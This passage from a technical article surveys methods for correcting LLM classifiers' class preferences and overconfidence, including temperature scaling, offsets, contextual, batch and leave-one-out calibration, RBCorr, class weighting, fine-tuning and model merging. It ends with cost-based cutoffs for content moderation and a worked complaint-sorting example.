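Llama is the exception. It is right on 54% of the items, so setting every confidence to 0.5 would give it an ECE of only 0.036. The fitted temperature gives a higher ECE because it minimises −ln p, which rewards keeping the differences between items. Llama flags nearly everything but still gives harmful items higher scores on average, and a model like this needs an offset as well as a temperature.

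Temperature scaling also leaves the items in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't help a moderator decide which ones to check. It therefore doesn't change the results of Hu's simulation, which sent the least confident half to a human. The error rate fell from 14% on all items to 4% on the rest for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one dataset often does not suit another. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) avoid the need for a separate labelled set by using the demonstrations already in the prompt. On eight tasks with randomly chosen demonstrations, fitting a temperature to the model's predictions on those demonstrations cut Phi-4-mini's average ECE from 25.7% to 9.1%. Calibformer, a small neural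 network they trained on three other models and ten other tasks, cut it to 7.2%. On four of the eight tasks, Calibformer reduced the ECE of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.2% to 4.5%.

Calibformer's inputs are the model's two highest probabilities for each item and three measures of how well the model did on the preceding item, but not the class the model chose. If two messages have the same top two probabilities after the same demonstrations, Calibformer gives them the same confidence, even if the model is usually right when it answers "no" and often wrong when it answers "yes".

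### Why one temperature cannot remove a tilt

Suppose the shop's model classifies 400 messages, half of them complaints. The messages fall into four groups of 100, and the model gives every message in a group the same log-odds of "yes". All the figures are invented.

| Log-odds of "yes" | Share that are complaints | Probability of "yes" | After T = 4 | After scale and offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
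| 7 | 88% | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.993 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| −1 | 12% | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The model answers "yes" to the first three groups, so it finds 188 of the 200 complaints (94%) but correctly classifies only 88 of the 200 other messages (44%).

The best single temperature, about 4, lowers ECE from 0.17 to 0.03. But in the third group the model still answers "yes" with confidence 0.56, even though only 27% of the messages are complaints. In the fourth group it answers "no" with the same confidence and is right 88% of the time. These errors cancel in ECE but not in class-wise error, which falls only from 0.25 to 0.17. BiasScore falls from 0.25 to 0.16, although the model still answers "yes" to 300 of the 400 messages.

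For two classes, the remedy is to add an offset b:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the slope *a* rescales confidence, as a temperature does, while *b* moves the boundary between the two answers. Here *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1.5 make every probability match the true share. The third group moves from "yes" to "no", which raises overall accuracy from 69% to about 80% but lowers accuracy on complaints from 94% to about 80%. The model now gets 161 of 200 messages right in each class.

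With more classes, vector scaling gives each class its own scale and offset, so the new score for class k is wₖzₖ + bₖ. *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, includes this method for miscalibration that differs by class. The extra parameters make it easier to overfit a small labelled set, and accuracy can fall because the method can change answers.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) instead uses a separate temperature for each predicted class, chosen so that the model's average confidence in that answer equals how often the answer is right. In the example, the temperatures are about 8 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". Confidence in both answers would then be right on average, but the model would still classify the third group as complaints.

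A single temperature is enough to restore calibration if training only sharpened a calibrated model. In the earlier example, where training multiplied log-odds of 0.3 and −0.1 by ten, a temperature of 10 restores the original probabilities exactly.

### Estimating a preference and removing it

Several methods estimate a model's bias toward each class and then remove it. They differ mainly in the inputs they use for the estimate.

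| Method | Inputs for the estimate |
|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Placeholders such as "N/A" or an empty string |
| Domain-context calibration | 20 strings of random words from the task's own texts, each as long as an average input |
| Leave-one-out calibration | The demonstrations in the prompt |
| Batch calibration | The unlabelled items that the model is classifying |
| RBCorr | About 100 labelled items, with equal numbers from each class |

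For the first three, p̂ₖ is the average probability of class k on these inputs, and the corrected score is pₖ / p̂ₖ. Batch calibration and RBCorr subtract an average log-probability instead:

corrected score for class k = ln pₖ − average of ln pₖ

In the shop's example, the average log-odds are 3. RBCorr would subtract 3, leaving 4, 2, −2 and −4, which would correct every answer that the tilt had changed. The confidence would still be too high, at 0.98 where 88% of the answers are right and 0.88 where 73% are. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 2 would fix that. With two classes, all five methods only add an offset to the log-odds before any final conversion to probabilities, so they don't correct general overconfidence.

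Each choice of inputs has a weakness. Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased model would give each answer equal probability on a placeholder. But an empty message is not a complaint, so "no" is arguably the right answer, and the correction would then push real messages towards "yes". Batch calibration can remove real information when the batch is unbalanced. If every message in a batch were a complaint, subtracting the average would make the model answer "no" to roughly half of them. Guo and Yuan treat batch calibration as a way to locate a bias, not as a fix to deploy.

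Reif and Schwartz designed leave-one-out calibration to use realistic inputs without needing more labelled data. Given eight demonstrations, the method removes each in turn and has the model classify it using the other seven, so the model cannot copy the answer from the prompt. It then averages the resulting probabilities within each true class before averaging across classes, as in BiasScore.

Labels of several tokens need an additional step, so Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense apply length normalisation and the placeholder correction to the whole label. They report more reliable confidence and gains of up to 10% in F1 over earlier methods.

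### Results on tuned models

In the 279-task experiment, contextual calibration hardly improved accuracy and substantially worsened RSD and BiasScore in the instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no demonstrations, but mostly failed on tuned models when the prompt had eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suspect this is because placeholders and random words are too unlike the curated text used to tune these models.

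Leave-one-out calibration did much better on tuned models with 8 or 16 demonstrations, and it improved both bias measures. RSD was still considerable afterwards.

Part of the improvement in BiasScore may come from the formula. Reif and Schwartz convert the corrected scores, pₖ / p̂ₖ, to probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. This also lowers high confidence. Suppose a model gives every answer with probability 1 and answers "yes" to 70% of a balanced set, so that p̂ is 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". The correction changes no answers, because a probability of zero stays zero after division. But the softmax lowers the probability of each "yes" answer to 0.81 and each "no" answer to 0.97, and BiasScore falls from 0.20 to 0.075. The improvement in RSD can't come from this effect, so leave-one-out calibration must also have improved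 the answers.

Bhatt and Ivanova compared three corrections on Llama 3.1 8B. These are averages over their ten datasets.

| Correction | Accuracy, base | Distance, base | Accuracy, tuned | Distance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 0.22 | 69.8% | 0.12 |
| Contextual calibration | 63.2% | 0.28 | 70.7% | 0.12 |
| Batch calibration | 68.4% | 0.11 | 71.1% | 0.07 |
| RBCorr | 68.9% | 0.05 | 71.5% | 0.04 |

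Contextual calibration helped the tuned model on yes/no questions and sentence pairs, but on the four multiple-choice sets it raised the average label-share distance from 0.05 to 0.14. RBCorr gave the lowest distance overall, but it made little difference to the tuned model on multiple-choice questions, where there was little preference to remove.

Before correction, the tuned model was 7.9 points more accurate than the base model, but after RBCorr it was only 2.6 points more accurate. On the bAbI reading questions, the difference shrank from 28 points to less than one. Most of the tuned model's advantage on these datasets apparently came from a weaker answer preference.

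On MMLU, Bhatt and Ivanova also compared RBCorr with PriDe, an earlier method for multiple-choice questions. RBCorr reduced RStd by 78% and 59% in the two Llama-2 base models, but by 53% and 35% in the chat versions. PriDe also reduced RStd less in the chat versions.

### Why corrections rarely transfer

Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a preference could be estimated once and the correction reused when only the model, the dataset or the prompt format changed. The new models came from the same family, and the new datasets used the same type of question. They counted a transfer as successful if it achieved at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction of a correction estimated for the new setting.

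| What changed | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy | Average change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 200 of 912 (22%) | +1.3 points | −0.025 |
| Model | 105 of 1,008 (10%) | −0.1 points | +0.030 |
| Prompt format | 65 of 624 (10%) | 0.0 points | +0.014 |

The success rates may be too pessimistic, because when the original correction had almost no effect, a transferred one can reach or miss 80% of that effect by chance. The averages are more informative. A correction from another dataset still helped slightly, while one from another model or prompt format made the answers less even. Anyone who rewrites a prompt or switches to a new model should therefore estimate the correction again. About 100 labelled items are usually enough, since larger sets added little accuracy.

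### Choosing weights to even out class accuracy

Lin and You search directly for class weights that make accuracies high and even. Each class gets a weight from a fixed scale, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the model chooses the class with the highest product of weight and probability. The weights minimise:

error rate + β × COBias − τ × Σ PMIₖ

The last term, pointwise mutual information, rewards agreement between the predicted and true classes. β and τ set the importance of each term. Ordinary gradient methods don't work because small changes in the weights can leave every answer the same, so Lin and You use simulated annealing, which changes one weight at a time and keeps any improvement. Early on, it sometimes accepts a worse set of weights to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

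On the AGNews articles, the weights removed most of the confusion between Business and Tech.

| Topic | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 85% | 86% | 85% | 91% |
| Sports | 98% | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| Business | 97% | 85% | 55% | 83% |
| Tech | 19% | 84% | 96% | 84% |

Llama-2-13B classified 805 more Tech articles correctly and 139 fewer Business articles. Overall accuracy rose from 75% to 88%, COBias fell from 0.42 to 0.07, and label-share distance fell from 0.20 to 0.01. The weights are the same for every article and can't add information about any one of them, so the model's probabilities must already have separated most Tech articles from Business articles.

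Averaged over all seven datasets, Llama-2-13B's accuracy rose from 59% to 69% and its COBias fell from 40.5 to 14.3 percentage points. The method needs labelled training data for each task. Multiplying a score by a weight adds an offset to its log, so weights between 0.1 and 1 limit the difference between two offsets to ln 10, or about 2.3. Correcting the shop's overconfident model, which has a tilt of 3, would need a finer scale with weights below 0.1.

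Lin and colleagues later allowed some classes to use a triangular function of the probability instead of a weight. This raised average accuracy to 72%, with a COBias of 15.0. But because such a function can rise and then fall, the resulting score may help choose a class but no longer works as a measure of confidence. For example, a function that peaks at 0.5 turns a probability of 0.5 into a score of 1 and a probability of 0.9 into a score of 0.2.

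### Retraining the model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Reif and Schwartz used it on Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, making five passes over 16 labelled examples per task. Accuracy and RSD improved in every setting, but BiasScore rose noticeably. Reif and Schwartz again infer a subtler bias from this rise. Sharpening could also explain it, since repeated training on a few examples tends to raise confidence.

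Fine-tuning on one task can also make a model favour a particular answer on other tasks. According to *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), a model tuned to detect toxic text answered "neutral" more often on product reviews than one tuned on film reviews. Balancing the training labels did not prevent this. A model tuned on product reviews with a larger, balanced share of negative examples leaned towards "negative" on film reviews.

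Zhao, Yang and Chen (2025), in *Debiasing the Fine-Grained Classification Task in LLMs with Bias-Aware PEFT*, aim to correct two problems during training: a model's preference for certain classes and its weak ability to tell classes apart. They found that both problems build up from the model's middle layers to its later ones. Their method therefore trains one middle layer, under 1% of the parameters, with two constraints that keep the labels balanced. In tests on 12 datasets and five models, it matched or beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning on task performance.

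Label smoothing, which makes the training targets less extreme, addresses confidence instead. Huang, Lu and Zeng tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with and without it, and tested each on three benchmarks. ECE was lower with smoothing in every comparison, and accuracy hardly changed. On MMLU after tuning on the Tulu 3 data, it fell from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma2-2B and from 0.050 to 0.012 for Llama3-8B. (Two models have identical figures on one benchmark, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

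Jin and colleagues build the scales and offsets of vector scaling into the training loss. They choose these values to make predictions on held-out inputs less concentrated, while the ordinary loss keeps the model accurate. This step does not use correct answers, so it cannot separate overconfident classes from underconfident ones. It suits models that are overconfident in every class, but might worsen calibration for an underconfident class.

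Model merging needs no further training. It mixes the parameters of the base and tuned versions, in the simplest case as:

merged parameters = (1 − λ) × base + λ × tuned

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier mostly merged the two models along an arc instead of a straight line. On expert-level science questions, a Llama 3.1 8B merge with λ = 0.7 was right 33% of the time and had an ECE of 0.065, compared with 29% and 0.320 for the tuned model. But as λ falls, merged models follow instructions less well and become more toxic. For a classifier, merging could also bring back some of the base model's stronger preference for certain answers, though they did not measure this effect.

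These studies tested their corrections on different problems.

| Correction | Accuracy by class | Preference for a class | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, Calibformer | Cannot change | Cannot change answers | ECE, all answers together |
| Contextual, domain-context and leave-one-out calibration | RSD | BiasScore | No |
| RBCorr | RStd, on MMLU only | Label-share distance | No |
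| Class weights | COBias | No separate measure | No |
| Few-shot LoRA | RSD | BiasScore | No |
| Label smoothing, model merging | No | No | ECE, all answers together |

None of the tests in the table measured whether confidence was justified for each class separately.

### When equal class accuracy is the wrong goal

A model can have similar accuracy across classes because it is equally bad at all of them. On RTE, a two-class test of whether one sentence follows from another, Lin and You's weights cut GPT-2-XL's COBias from 82 to 7 points, but its overall accuracy fell from 55% to 51%, about the same as guessing.

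On the drug-interaction test, the weights cut Llama-2-13B's COBias from 46 to 8 points and raised its accuracy from 7% to 40%. But about 83% of the test examples are negative, so a rule that always answers "Negative" would be more accurate than the reweighted model, though it would never find an interaction. Which classifier is more useful depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which neither COBias nor overall accuracy measures.

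Some classes are also harder than others, and *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) found that this causes gaps in recall even when every class has the same number of training examples. Training on more of the hard examples reduced the gaps. An offset doesn't teach the model anything new about a hard class, so it can help that class only by moving answers away from other classes. On AGNews the gains outweighed the losses, but they may not elsewhere.

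Hu compares content moderators by their expected cost per item, with the cost of a false alarm set to 1. Here π is the share of content that is harmful and λ is the cost of a miss:

cost = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

With 5% harmful content, Hu's error rates give these costs.

| Moderator | Accuracy on benign items | Accuracy on harmful items | Cost, λ = 1 | Cost, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
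| OLMo-2-7B | 90% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 91% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Flag nothing | 100% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, OLMo does better than Qwen despite its very uneven accuracy, but flagging nothing does better still. Few platforms would accept flagging nothing, which suggests that they consider a miss much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, Qwen is the best of the three options.

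With a calibrated probability, the cutoff can be set from how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm, an item that is harmful with probability p has an expected loss of λp if passed and 1 − p if flagged. Flagging therefore has the lower expected loss when p is above 1 / (1 + λ), which is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad and about 0.09 when a miss is ten times as bad.

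The probabilities must also match the real mix of classes. After the scale and offset, the shop's four groups have log-odds of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which are right when half the messages are complaints. If only 5% are complaints, and each kind of message otherwise stays the same, the shop has to subtract ln 19, or 2.94, from each of these values. The probabilities of a complaint become 0.28, 0.13, 0.019 and 0.007. If missing a complaint is as bad as a false alarm, the shop should send nothing to the complaints tray. If it is ten times as bad, the shop should send the first two groups, which gives an accuracy of about 80% on both classes. If it is 60 times as bad, the cutoff drops to 0.016 and the third group belongs in the tray too. The model gave these same answers before any correction, with accuracies of 94% on complaints and 44% on other messages.
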